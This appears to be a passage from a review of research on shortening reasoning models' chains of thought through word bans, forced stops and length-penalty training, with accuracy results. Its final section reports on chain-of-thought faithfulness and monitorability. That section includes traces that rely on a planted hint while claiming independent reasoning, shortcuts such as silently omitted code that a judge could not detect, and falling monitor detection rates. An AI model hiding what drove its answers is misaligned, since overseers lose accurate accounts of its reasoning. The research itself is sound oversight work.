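Wang and colleagues' method, NoWait, bans words associated with reflection but lets the model stop on its own. They collected frequent words from 32 runs of QwQ-32B on AIME 2025. The final list of 17 includes "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", but also common words such as "but", "now" and "any". Before the model generates each token, the software gives a very low score to every token containing one of these words. The team removed accidental matches from the ban by hand, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".

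On three mathematics competitions, NoWait cut QwQ-32B's output by 16% to 31%, and accuracy changed by between −2.0 and +4.3 points. It reduced accuracy more on questions about images. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking lost accuracy on all four image benchmarks. On EMMA-mini, its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5% and its output fell by 60%.

Models can still check their work under the ban. In one example, Qwen3-32B still rejected an invalid root of an equation, in fewer words than without the ban. But the list of banned words also includes "maybe", so the ban could make a trace sound more certain than the model is. The team's measurements of accuracy and length wouldn't detect that.

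### Penalising hesitation in quantized models

In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) penalised such words instead of banning them. They studied quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. When they reduced the weights of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to 3 bits with a method called AWQ, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and its traces grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400.

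The team used GPT-5 to classify the errors. The original model reached the right answer but didn't give it as its final answer in 19 of its 72 errors. The 3-bit version did this in 139 of its 265 errors.

The team then gave both versions the same text and compared their probabilities for the next token. The two differed most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and least at mathematical and formatting tokens. The differences were largest where the original model was unsure what to write next, so small rounding errors could change the choice to a word that starts another check.

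The penalty subtracts a fixed amount λ from the scores of 50 tokens that express hesitation or a change of direction. In the earlier example, where "Wait" scores 3 and "So" scores 2, setting λ to 2 lowers the probability of "Wait" from 73% to 27%.

The team penalised three other sets of 50 tokens as controls. The table shows averages for the 1.5B model over six quantized versions and five benchmarks, with λ between 0.5 and 4.

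| Penalised tokens | Trace length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Markers of hesitation | 12% to 23% shorter | Unchanged or slightly higher |
| Tokens at which the two versions differ most | Shorter when λ is small | Lower when λ is large |
| Tokens at which they differ least | Up to 41% longer | Up to 9.5 points lower |
| Random tokens | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |

Some of the tokens with the largest differences, such as "so", can help a model reach a conclusion. The random tokens are a weak control, because most tokens are very unlikely at any given point and penalising them changes little. A test in the opposite direction is more convincing. Raising the scores of the hesitation markers made traces up to 445% longer and reduced accuracy by up to 34 points.

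The reduction of 12% to 23% applies to the 1.5B model. Across five models, at full precision and under the harshest quantization, the reduction ranged from 4.1% to 28.0%. Those results use the best λ for each version of a model, so the accuracy figures are probably somewhat higher than they would be on new problems. On MATH-500, the penalty raised the 3-bit model's accuracy from 47.0% to 61.2%. Errors in which the model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it fell from 139 to 58, while other errors rose from 126 to 136.

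### When more thinking lowers accuracy

Muennighoff and colleagues found that shorter traces can be more accurate even when they aren't cut off. They sampled s1-32B repeatedly on each AIME problem until its trace was below a given length, and accuracy was higher with tighter limits. They suggest that traces grow when the model has to recover from mistakes, so the extra length is a result of the mistakes rather than their cause.

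A better test is to make the same model think longer about the same question. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) does this by adding "Wait" whenever the model would otherwise stop, a set number of times or until the trace reaches an exact length. Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, such as simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details. Claude models became more distracted by these details as they reasoned longer.

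Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, looked for cases where a model reaches a correct answer and then changes it to a wrong one. They split each trace into steps at its line breaks and made the model answer before the first step and after each one. If the model gave the right answer at some point but a wrong one at the end, they called this harmful overthinking. If the final answer was still right, they called the extra text verbose overthinking. The table gives their accuracy figures for text-only questions.

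| Model | Benchmark | No trace | Full trace | Stopped at first right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1 | GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

By this measure, Qwen3 reached and then lost the right answer on 22% of GPQA questions and a third of AIME problems. But as in *The Halt Vector*, the stopping point is chosen using the answer key, so a real stopping rule can't achieve the accuracies in the last column. The method also counts lucky guesses as correct. Five independent guesses at a question with four options include the right one 76% of the time, and Qwen3's GPQA traces averaged 125 steps.

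Caldarella and colleagues reply that on questions about images, harmful overthinking was more common when models had to write their own answers (24%) than when they chose from a list (11%). Guessing would produce the opposite pattern. Guessing also can't explain much of the gap on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, though some of that gap could still come from models wavering between two candidate answers.

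On the image benchmarks, a practical rule that stopped reasoning once the answer had stayed the same for two steps cut traces from 17.2 steps to 5.1. However, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%, and harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 14.1%. The rule also stops at stable wrong answers, including some the model would have corrected if it had continued.

### Missing steps or disruption

When accuracy falls after a forced stop, the interruption itself may cause some of the errors, rather than the loss of the missing text. Models learn to write the end marker when they have finished reasoning, often just after stating an answer, but a forced stop can put it after a half-finished argument. The model also has no warning of the cut, so it can't plan a shorter solution, as it might with the reasoning-effort settings of some released models.

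Koh and colleagues separated the two causes by varying how the model stopped while keeping the shortened traces the same. DEER lowered the 1.5B model's average accuracy from 51.7% to 42.5%. Increasing attention to the end marker raised it to 48.0% without restoring any of the missing text, so more than half of the loss came from how the model handled the stop. With the 14B model, adding a phrase before the marker to announce the answer raised accuracy from 73.3% to 74.6% and shortened answers from 1,252 tokens to 444.

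A correct answer after the chain of thought is cut is also ambiguous, because the model may have redone the missing work in its answer or within its forward passes. Researchers can check for this work in the answer by reading or limiting the answer, but they can't check for it in the forward passes.

Cutting a trace short doesn't change the text before the cut. An overseer can therefore still read an admission in the first sentence that the model is relying on a colleague's note, but will miss any admission that would have come after the cut. Training a model to be brief, by contrast, can change the whole trace, including the first sentence.

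## Training with a length penalty: effects on accuracy

Developers can use reinforcement learning to reward short correct answers more than long ones, so that the model learns to reason briefly instead of having its trace cut short. The loss of accuracy depends on which answers the reward compares, how strongly it penalises length, and when the penalty begins.

### A reward for short correct answers

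Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, reward each rollout with

R = accuracy × (1 − α·σ(z)).

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variable z is the rollout's length minus the mean length of the correct rollouts for the same question, with the result divided by the standard deviation of those correct rollouts' lengths. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns z into a number between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

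Suppose a model answers a question correctly four times, using 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 tokens. The mean length is 700 tokens and the standard deviation is 224. With α = 0.4, the rewards range from 0.92 for the shortest answer to 0.68 for the longest. The training algorithm computes each rollout's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other rollouts in the group from its own reward. The last two columns show the advantages if the group contains only these four rollouts, and if it also contains four wrong answers.

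| Tokens | z | σ(z) | Reward | Advantage, no wrong answers | Advantage, four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −1.34 | 0.21 | 0.92 | +0.16 | +0.59 |
| 600 | −0.45 | 0.39 | 0.84 | +0.06 | +0.51 |
| 800 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.76 | −0.06 | +0.41 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 | 0.79 | 0.68 | −0.16 | +0.32 |

The pressure to be brief is greatest on easy questions. If the model is always right, training makes the two longer answers less likely, even though they are correct. If it is right only half the time, training makes all four correct answers more likely and the wrong ones, at −0.46, less likely.

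This reward doesn't work well with standard GRPO, which also divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the group without wrong answers, the advantages would become +1.32, +0.50, −0.50 and −1.32. They would be the same with α = 0.04, because a weaker penalty shrinks the differences and the standard deviation by the same factor. When Arora and Zanette tried this division, length and accuracy both fell sharply, so they left it out.

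They also prove that the penalty does not reduce accuracy in an idealised setting where the model can choose any response to each question. Even a long correct answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one, so such a model will choose only correct answers. A real model learns habits that it applies to many questions, so the penalty can favour a less accurate style. Suppose a brief style is right 85% of the time and gets a reward of 0.92 for each correct answer, while a thorough style is right 95% of the time and gets 0.68. The brief style then has the higher average reward, 0.78 against 0.65. With a weaker penalty (α = 0.1), the thorough style has the higher average, 0.87 against 0.83.

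### Accuracy at different penalty strengths

Arora and Zanette trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B on 3,200 mathematics problems for only 100 steps. The table gives accuracy and average tokens for the 7B model.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6%, 1,626 | 93.3%, 4,044 | 55.7%, 13,173 |
| α = 0 | 93.6%, 1,346 | 92.7%, 3,340 | 53.7%, 11,725 |
| α = 0.1 | 91.7%, 813 | 92.1%, 2,824 | 51.3%, 10,893 |
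| α = 0.2 | 88.9%, 249 | 88.3%, 1,978 | 53.3%, 9,209 |
| α = 0.4 | 82.3%, 106 | 83.3%, 1,719 | 51.3%, 9,832 |

Training shortened responses even without the length penalty. At α = 0, where the reward doesn't depend on length, MATH500 responses shrank by 17%. At α = 0.1 they shrank by 30% in total, so more than half of that reduction may come from reinforcement learning itself. Arora and Zanette suggest that this happened because the model had been trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces, never with a reward, or because the training problems were too easy.

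The strongest penalty lowered accuracy most on the easiest benchmark, GSM8K, where it removed 93% of the tokens and accuracy fell by 10 points. On AIME, it removed 25% of the tokens and accuracy fell by 4 points, which could be chance with 300 sampled answers. Steering and forced stops mostly lowered accuracy more on hard problems. The difference is probably because the penalty compares the length of each correct answer only with that of other correct answers to the same question. Even if a model solves a problem in 150 tokens, the reward still favours a rollout that takes 100.

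The speed of shortening may also affect accuracy. At α = 0.4, length fell very quickly early in training, and Arora and Zanette suspect that the model had no time to adapt.

### Requested lengths and hard limits

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, adds a separate length term to the reward for correctness. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You’re Right*, give the formula as

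λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest)/(longest − shortest),

where the shortest and longest rollouts come from the same group. A correct rollout receives λ, and a wrong one receives λ only if it is negative. A long wrong answer therefore earns less than a short wrong answer, which Arora and Zanette's reward treats alike. Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, report that a model shortened in this way scored 60.8% on AIME 2024 with an average of 3,272 tokens.

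Unlike the previous two rewards, the one in *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) lets a user choose the length. *L1* adds an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each training question and subtracts 0.0003 from the reward for every token the response is over or under the target. With that instruction, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens gets a reward of 1 and one of 400 tokens gets 0.82, so the model also learns to lengthen responses that would be too short. A variant, L1-Max, treats the number as a maximum and gives correct answers a higher reward the further they stay below it.

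On mathematics, L1's average length was within about 3% of the requested length. Because overshoots and undershoots cancel in that average, the typical (root-mean-square) error for a single response was larger, at 18%. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 was 20 to 25 points more accurate than budget forcing applied to the model it started from, because it could fit a complete solution within the limit. L1-Max matched a version of the same model trained with a 4,000-token limit and no requested length. Training can therefore avoid much of the accuracy loss caused by cutting a trace midway.

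*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) imposes a hard length limit during training. A rollout gets a reward of 1 if a correct answer appears within the first L tokens and 0 otherwise. The team lowers L from 4,000 to 3,000 and then 2,000, letting the model adapt at each stage. The table compares the models before training and after the last stage.

| Model | MATH500 accuracy | Tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens |
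|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 82.9% → 83.2% | 5,560 → 1,938 | 29.4% → 27.1% | 15,484 → 5,631 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 88.5% → 86.9% | 3,084 → 1,881 | 40.3% → 36.5% | 9,463 → 5,301 |
| QwQ-32B | 95.1% → 93.8% | 4,289 → 2,162 | 78.8% → 72.5% | 13,822 → 7,631 |

Here accuracy fell more on the hard problems. A fixed limit gives the model no reason to shorten a solution that already fits, but it gives no reward for a correct solution that needs 5,000 tokens. The models still wrote far more than 2,000 tokens on AIME when the test allowed it, so they hadn't simply learned to stop at 2,000.

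The size of the AIME losses also reflects how the team selected models. At each stage, it kept the version with the shortest responses whose accuracy on older AIME problems was within 10% of the original model's. QwQ-32B's drop from 78.8% to 72.5% is a relative loss of 8%, close to that limit. With a stricter limit, the team would presumably have kept a more accurate model with longer responses.

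On MATH500, only R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had no earlier reinforcement learning, kept its accuracy. DeepScaleR, which is the same model after reinforcement learning, lost accuracy, as did QwQ-32B. As in Arora and Zanette's experiment, a model without earlier reinforcement learning can gain accuracy from the training itself, and this gain can hide a loss caused by the length penalty.

### Waiting until the model can solve the problem

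A model that is still learning may need long attempts to find a method that works. Yuan and colleagues applied Kimi's reward, which penalizes length, from the start of training on logic puzzles. Responses quickly became very short, and accuracy became unstable or fell. According to Yuan and colleagues, Kimi Team saw the same risk and used the penalty only in a later stage. This protects learning, but the earlier stage still uses the compute needed for long rollouts.

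Yuan and colleagues therefore penalize only correct answers that are longer than the shortest correct one by more than a set margin. The penalty switches off when accuracy on the current batch falls too far below the best so far, and returns when accuracy recovers.

On the logic puzzles, this reward raised accuracy from 79% with ordinary training to 93% and cut final responses from 2,632 tokens to 535. Kimi's two-stage procedure reached 82% with 763 tokens. On mathematics problems, using a training set-up from DeepScaleR, the delayed penalty cut responses from 3,072 tokens to 1,700, while average accuracy hardly changed (47.2% and 48.0%).

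Arora and Zanette's reward did much worse in the same tests than in their own paper. Yuan and colleagues measured 57.8% on MATH500 with α = 0.1, whereas Arora and Zanette's 1.5B model scored 81.9% with the same α. Such comparisons may depend on details like how each team computes advantages.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, Li, Duo and colleagues (2025) penalize length on a problem only if all eight rollouts are correct, which they take as a sign that the model has mastered it. Rollouts up to the median length then receive no penalty, and above the median the penalty rises linearly to 1 for the longest. The measured length includes the answer as well as the trace, so the model can't avoid the penalty by moving its reasoning into the answer.

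The next table shows these rewards for the four correct rollouts from the beginning of the section. The values assume a requested length of 600 tokens for L1, a limit of 700 for ThinkPrune and a margin of 200 for Yuan and colleagues, with the length terms at full weight.

| Reward | 400 tokens | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | A wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0 |
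| Kimi Team | 1.50 | 1.17 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0, or less if long |
| L1, exact length | 0.94 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0, or less if off target |
| ThinkPrune | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Li, Duo and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0, and no penalty for the others |

Arora and Zanette's reward and Kimi's always give the highest score to the shortest correct rollout in the group, even when all the rollouts are already short. The other four rewards stop increasing once an answer is short enough.

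Selective penalties still reduce accuracy somewhat. Li, Duo and colleagues used such a penalty to train MiMo-7B-RL, a Xiaomi reasoning model that writes about 22,000 tokens per AIME problem. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points when responses were 19% shorter, by 1.5 points when they were 28% shorter, and by 2.7 points when they were 38% shorter.

According to the abstract, responses become 20% to 40% shorter with comparable or higher accuracy, but in the experiments, AIME accuracy rose above its starting level only when responses regained most of the length they had lost. After the penalty phase, the team trained the models again for accuracy alone. The penalty shortened Qwen3-30B-A3B's responses by 21%, but after this further training they were 10% shorter than at the start. After a second round of both phases, accuracy was more than 1 point above its starting level, but responses were only 3% shorter.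 MiMo-7B-RL also ended about 1 point more accurate and 3% shorter. The regrowth suggests that some of the extra length helped accuracy, although ordinary reinforcement learning can also add useless length.

Other teams continuously adjust the penalty's strength. *LEASH*, by Li, Ma and colleagues, treats length as a constraint and updates the penalty as the model's abilities change, because a fixed penalty is hard to tune. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* describes a similar method that ties the penalty to the model's current accuracy.

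### Fine-tuning on shortened traces

A developer can also shorten traces first and then train the model to imitate them. *TokenSkip* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model's own correct traces, uses a small language model to score each token's importance, and deletes the lowest-scoring tokens. This mostly keeps equations and removes words such as "so" and "since". For example, a sentence explaining that Marcus is five years younger than Deanna, who is 26, is reduced to little more than the names and "26 − 5 21". *TokenSkip* then fine-tunes the model on traces shortened by different amounts. The share of tokens to keep is written after each question, so that a user can later choose it.

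Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct went from 313 tokens to 181 on GSM8K and lost less than 0.4 points of accuracy. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost more: when asked to keep half its tokens, its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 78.2% on GSM8K and from 48.6% to 40.2% on MATH-500. Some of the MATH-500 loss may come from truncation, because the maximum response length was lowered in proportion to the requested share of tokens.

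These are conventional models whose traces were already short. TokenSkip removes words from a single line of argument, whereas most of the excess in a reasoning model's trace is extra checks and second attempts. When Arora and Zanette fine-tuned the 7B reasoning model on its own shortest correct responses, its AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 55.7% to 20.0%, far below its accuracy with any of their length penalties. A model trained by imitation in this way copies the brevity of successful attempts without learning when brevity fails, whereas reinforcement learning has it keep producing new attempts and reduces its reward when a shorter one fails.

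CoT-Valve fine-tunes a model to reason concisely, then scales the resulting change in weights to get longer or shorter traces. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.40, for example, applying half the change gives 0.45. The change resembles a steering vector, except that it is added to the weights instead of the activations. A developer can set the length without training a separate model for each setting, but still has to measure accuracy at each one.

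### The best length after training

The studies so far use different models, data and amounts of training, so they can't establish how far a developer should shorten the chain of thought. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026, listed at ICML 2026) kept these factors the same and varied the length control.

The researchers trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with five reward or loss designs, including Arora and Zanette's, at several strengths. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base with one of the designs without a length penalty and with ALP, a penalty proportional to length and to the share of rollouts that solve the problem. For each model and subject, every version had the same number of training steps. The tests covered four mathematics benchmarks and, for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, two programming benchmarks, with 16 or 64 answers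 per problem.

In most cases, accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. The accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B peaked on all four mathematics benchmarks and both programming benchmarks. The pattern was weaker for Qwen3-1.7B, whose version without a penalty matched or slightly outperformed the best penalised version.

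The team also measured "mode accuracy", the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is correct. Mode accuracy kept rising with length even where ordinary accuracy levelled off or fell. An invented example with two problems and ten answers to each shows how this can happen.

| | Medium-length version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 10 right | 7 right, 3 different wrong answers |
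| Problem B | 4 right, 6 with the same wrong answer | 6 right, 4 different wrong answers |
| Ordinary accuracy | 14/20 = 70% | 13/20 = 65% |
| Mode accuracy | 1/2 = 50% | 2/2 = 100% |
| Answers outside the most common group | 20% | 35% |

The long version's most common answer is right on both problems, but any single answer is less reliable. Nohara and colleagues call the measure in the last row "mode leakage". In three of the four cases they examine most closely, mode leakage was lowest near the best length and rose when responses were shorter or longer. Answers varied in very short responses because the model had not settled on one, and its most common answer was wrong more often. Answers also varied in very long responses, although the most common one was right more often than at shorter lengths.

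The best length therefore depends on how people use the model. For a single attempt, it is near the length where accuracy peaks, but a model that writes longer chains of thought may do better when users sample many answers and take the most common one, though this takes much more compute.

Nohara and colleagues checked two other explanations on the 1.5B model. Strongly penalised versions still did worse when every version had the same training time, so training on fewer tokens doesn't fully explain their lower accuracy. Accuracy also still peaked at an intermediate length when the test limit was doubled from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, so the long versions did worse not just because they needed more room. However, most responses that passed 32,000 tokens also passed 64,000, which suggests that some were stuck in loops, and these could still cause part of the long versions' decline.

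In theory, the trade-off between errors per step and the number of steps would also produce a peak. *Critical Thinking* (2025) also found a best length for each combination of task and model, but it relied on natural variation in length, so harder questions could have produced both longer and worse answers. Nohara and colleagues avoid that problem by changing the training. However, their models are small, and each point on the curves comes from one version of a model, so the exact position of a peak is uncertain.

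### Harder and unfamiliar problems

The clearest exception to this peak in accuracy was AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics benchmarks, where both Qwen3 models became steadily more accurate as their responses got longer. The 1.7B model rose from 27.4% to 35.6%, and the 4B model from 13.3% to 21.5%. If accuracy does peak on this benchmark, it peaks beyond the longest responses in the study. A developer who sets the penalty using easier problems could therefore make responses too short for hard ones.

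Penalties that depend on the model's success rate reduce this risk, because they act mainly on problems the model already solves. For Arora and Zanette's 7B model, training with α = 0.2 instead of α = 0 cut token use by 82% on GSM8K and 21% on AIME 2024. The average saving across easy and hard benchmarks is a poor guide to token use on hard problems, where traces are longest.

Brevity learned on mathematics also carries over to other subjects. Li, Duo and colleagues tested a version of MiMo-7B-RL that had lost 3 points on AIME. Its responses were 35% shorter on GPQA-Diamond, where it lost 0.4 points, and 22% shorter on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, where it lost 1.3 points. On programming problems its responses were 32% shorter and it gained 3.7 points, which the team attributes to fewer responses reaching the length limit. The ability to match a requested length carries over less well.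 L1's average response length differed from the requested length by 21% on unfamiliar reasoning tests and by 41% on general-knowledge questions.

On easy questions, much of the removed text is redundant. When asked for 1 + 1, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B originally discussed binary numbers, set theory and the Peano axioms before answering. After training with α = 0.4, its trace was three sentences long. In an example from ThinkPrune, the part of the trace that restates the problem shrank from 453 tokens to 166, and the trained model then had room to find and correct a mistake.

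Words associated with self-correction were also about half as frequent in L1's traces at 512 tokens as at 4,096. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes penalising such words directly, using a reward that falls with each "wait", "hmm" or similar word in a correct response. Near the end of training, mathematics responses contained 0.6 of these words on average, compared with 7.3 without the penalty. Word counts can't establish whether the model checks its work less or still checks it without using these words.

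## Tests of faithfulness and monitorability after length training

Researchers can test whether a shorter trace still shows what influenced an answer by running a hint test, or by checking whether the trace helps to predict the model's other answers. Teams have run both kinds of test on models trained to be brief, with conflicting results.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

A later version of Arora and Zanette's paper adds a hint test of the models they trained with different strengths of length penalty (α). A program searches each trace for keywords from the hint, such as "Stanford" and "professor", and counts the trace as faithful if it finds them. By this measure, faithfulness falls as the penalty grows.

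In 2026 two researchers repeated the test and reached the opposite conclusion. They considered the keyword count too generous, because a model can write that the professor favours C, say it must reason for itself, and then answer C anyway. They had a judge model decide whether the trace presents the answer as depending on the hint. This stricter rate rose with α on Arora and Zanette's own models. When the researchers counted mentions, they reproduced the original results for all but one model.

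Both findings can be true of the same traces. Suppose 100 answers switch to the hinted option before training and another 100 after it.

| What the trace does | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Presents the answer as depending on the hint | 30 | 45 |
| Mentions the hint but claims to reason independently | 40 | 10 |
| Never mentions the hint | 30 | 45 |

In this example, the share of traces that mention the hint falls from 70% to 55%, while the share that attribute the answer to it rises from 30% to 45%. A length penalty could easily have this effect, because the model can drop a remark about the professor that plays no part in the argument. After training, an overseer who investigates every trace that mentions a hint would miss more cases, while one who acts only on a clear statement of reliance would miss fewer.

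The position of the hint in the prompt also changed the keyword rate considerably. The researchers had to try several positions to reproduce the original figures. For their main tests, they put the hint in the middle of the question, a position that is common in other studies and changed the most answers.

They then trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B with the same reward and tested them on 5,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The stricter rate again rose with both α and the number of training steps. It rose roughly in proportion to how much training had shortened the models' solutions on MATH-500. The most compressed version of Qwen3-4B wrote about 15% as much as the original.

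The rate can rise even when just as many influences go unreported. If the traces for 20 of 40 switched answers acknowledge the hint before training, and those for 40 of 60 do so afterwards, the rate rises from 50% to 67%, but the number that don't acknowledge it stays at 20. Interpreting the rate therefore also requires knowing how many answers the hint changed.

### Comparing traces of equal length

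In the 2025 hint study, faithful traces were shorter than unfaithful ones, so length training might raise the faithfulness rate just by making the model write more of the short traces it already sometimes wrote.

To test this, the two researchers grouped Qwen3-4B's traces by length and computed the original model's faithfulness rate in each group. They then calculated what its overall rate would be if its traces had the same mix of lengths as the trained model's. Suppose the original model is faithful in 60% of short traces and 40% of long ones, and 20% of its traces are short. Its overall rate is 44%. If 80% of the trained model's traces are short, the change in length alone would raise the rate to 56%. If the trained model actually reaches 73%, length accounts for 12 of the 29 points gained and leaves 17, or 59%, unexplained.

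For the most strongly penalised model in this comparison, length left about 59% of the increase unexplained. It may not explain the other 41% either, because short traces may come from different questions, and the questions could account for that part of the increase instead.

The researchers found no convincing explanation for the rest. They tried to find a direction in the activations that represents faithfulness, but steering with it could only increase faithfulness, not reduce it. They suspect that the direction represented writing about the hint. Traces in which the model wavers between the correct answer and the hinted one suggested another explanation. Citing the hint may be the only way for the model to choose between them, and length training may change how often this happens. Among traces of similar length, those that used "wait" frequently tended to be more faithful, but the researchers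 didn't establish a cause.

The improvement may also have a limit. Before and after training, faithfulness was highest for traces of middling length, so a stronger penalty could make most traces too short to be in that range. The researchers couldn't test this because attempts to make the traces even shorter damaged the model.

They also showed the model its trace after each switched answer and asked whether the hint had been a significant input. They asked a negated version too, because models tend to favour either yes or no whatever the question. The model scored 1 if it admitted using the hint both times and 0.5 if it did so once. Where the trace had mentioned the hint, the penalised model was more likely than the original model to admit using it. It was also more likely to do so when both models read the same traces, written by the original model. But in that comparison the penalised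 model is interpreting another model's text, so it can't be reporting its own decision. The result may only show that it is more willing to attribute an answer to a hint.

### Shortcuts that leave no trace

The hint test covers one kind of influence. The same two researchers also looked for shortcuts on ordinary tasks by comparing versions of Qwen3-4B trained with and without the length penalty.

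In one task, the model had to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained only one, "independant". The original model checked the text word by word and was right in 94% of runs. After training with α = 0.4, accuracy fell to 84%. In half of the wrong answers, the model had checked whole paragraphs at a time and found no mistakes. With about 100 runs per model, the drop is 2.3 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Prompting the model to go step by step restored the word-by-word method. Although the trace is short, a reader can still see that the model checked paragraphs instead of words.

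The trace was less helpful in a programming task. The model had to move one function out of a block of code and return the whole block. The most compressed version moved the function correctly but often stopped copying at the function's original position, leaving out the rest of the code. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later part needed editing, the model included that part and its accuracy recovered. It had apparently skipped only text that it would have copied unchanged. A judge model could not tell from the traces that the model would leave out code.

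Training can therefore make a model mention hints more often while it takes other shortcuts without mentioning them. The hint test would not detect a shortcut such as omitting code, because it involves no planted hint.

### A hint test with the opposite result

A different hint test found a clear loss of monitorability and faithfulness in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B after researchers trained them towards different target lengths. At the shortest trace lengths, a monitor's detection rate fell from 60% to 48% for the 4B model and from 69% to 49% for the 14B model, according to NeuronFeed's *Length penalties in AI reasoning models reduce transparency*, a news summary of the research. A conservative estimate of faithfulness fell to 69.4% and 63.1% of its original level, respectively. The models kept most of their accuracy, and the hints still changed their answers about as often as before.

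This team also controlled for length, but by randomly deleting sentences from the original models' full traces until they were as short as the trained models' traces. The trained models still mentioned the hint far less often.

Random deletion is a hard standard for short traces to meet, however, because it often keeps at least one mention of a hint that the long trace repeats. If a long trace mentions the hint in five sentences and the researchers delete 80% of all sentences, at least one mention survives in 67% of cases. A model that writes a complete short argument has no reason to repeat the hint that often, and may mention it once or not at all. The control therefore shows that training did more than remove sentences at random, but not that the trained models are less open than the original models are in their own short traces. The two researchers made that comparison with Qwen3-4B.

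### Predicting a model's other answers

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three ways of applying length pressure and measured faithfulness and monitorability separately. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think on about 2,200 competition mathematics problems, using ThinkPrune's hard length limit, Kimi's reward for being shorter than other rollouts, or L1's requested lengths. They tested the L1 models at requested lengths of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, giving 15 trained settings across the three models.

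Their test of faithfulness, which uses no hints, assumes that a good explanation of one decision helps an observer predict similar decisions. In one task, the model reads a description of a patient and predicts whether she has diabetes. Three other language models see this case and the model's answer, then predict its answer for a similar patient, for example one with a higher genetic risk. They make this prediction once without the model's trace and once with it. The other six tasks include predicting whether an employee will leave a company and choosing whom a self-driving car should spare.

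If the predictors are right in a share a₀ of cases without the trace and a₁ with it, the faithfulness score is

(a₁ − a₀)/(1 − a₀).

For the original Qwen3-8B, the trace raised the predictors' accuracy from 68.3% to 77.8%. That is 9.5 of a possible 31.7 points, a score of about 30%. The table shows the scores for all models, with accuracy on MATH-500 in brackets.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
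|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% (92%) | 32.7% (89%) | 38.4% (92%) |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6% (91%) | 29.0% (93%) | 38.5% (93%) |
| Kimi's reward | 33.1% (91%) | 23.0% (90%) | 29.7% (90%) |
| L1, 512 tokens | 30.6% (68%) | 24.6% (69%) | 21.5% (68%) |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 26.4% (70%) | 24.3% (75%) | 21.3% (71%) |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 25.3% (87%) | 26.4% (87%) | 20.3% (67%) |

Faithfulness was significantly lower than before training in 11 of the 15 settings. But faithfulness didn't always fall when traces got shorter. Kimi's reward cut Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% on these tasks and raised its score, while ThinkPrune cut them by 42% and left the score almost unchanged.

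Shorter traces can't explain some of the losses either. When asked for 3,000 tokens, the L1 versions of the two Qwen models wrote only about 10% less than the originals on general-knowledge questions, yet their faithfulness scores fell by 4.5 and 6.3 points. The training had changed something besides the length of the traces.

At 512 tokens, all three L1 models were also 20 to 24 points less accurate on MATH-500. Olmo3-7B didn't learn to follow the requested lengths, and wrote between 1,231 and 1,422 tokens per MATH-500 problem whichever length the prompt asked for. Its low faithfulness scores may reflect poor training more than short traces. ThinkPrune and Kimi's reward lowered MATH-500 accuracy by at most 2 points, and faithfulness fell in only three of their six settings.

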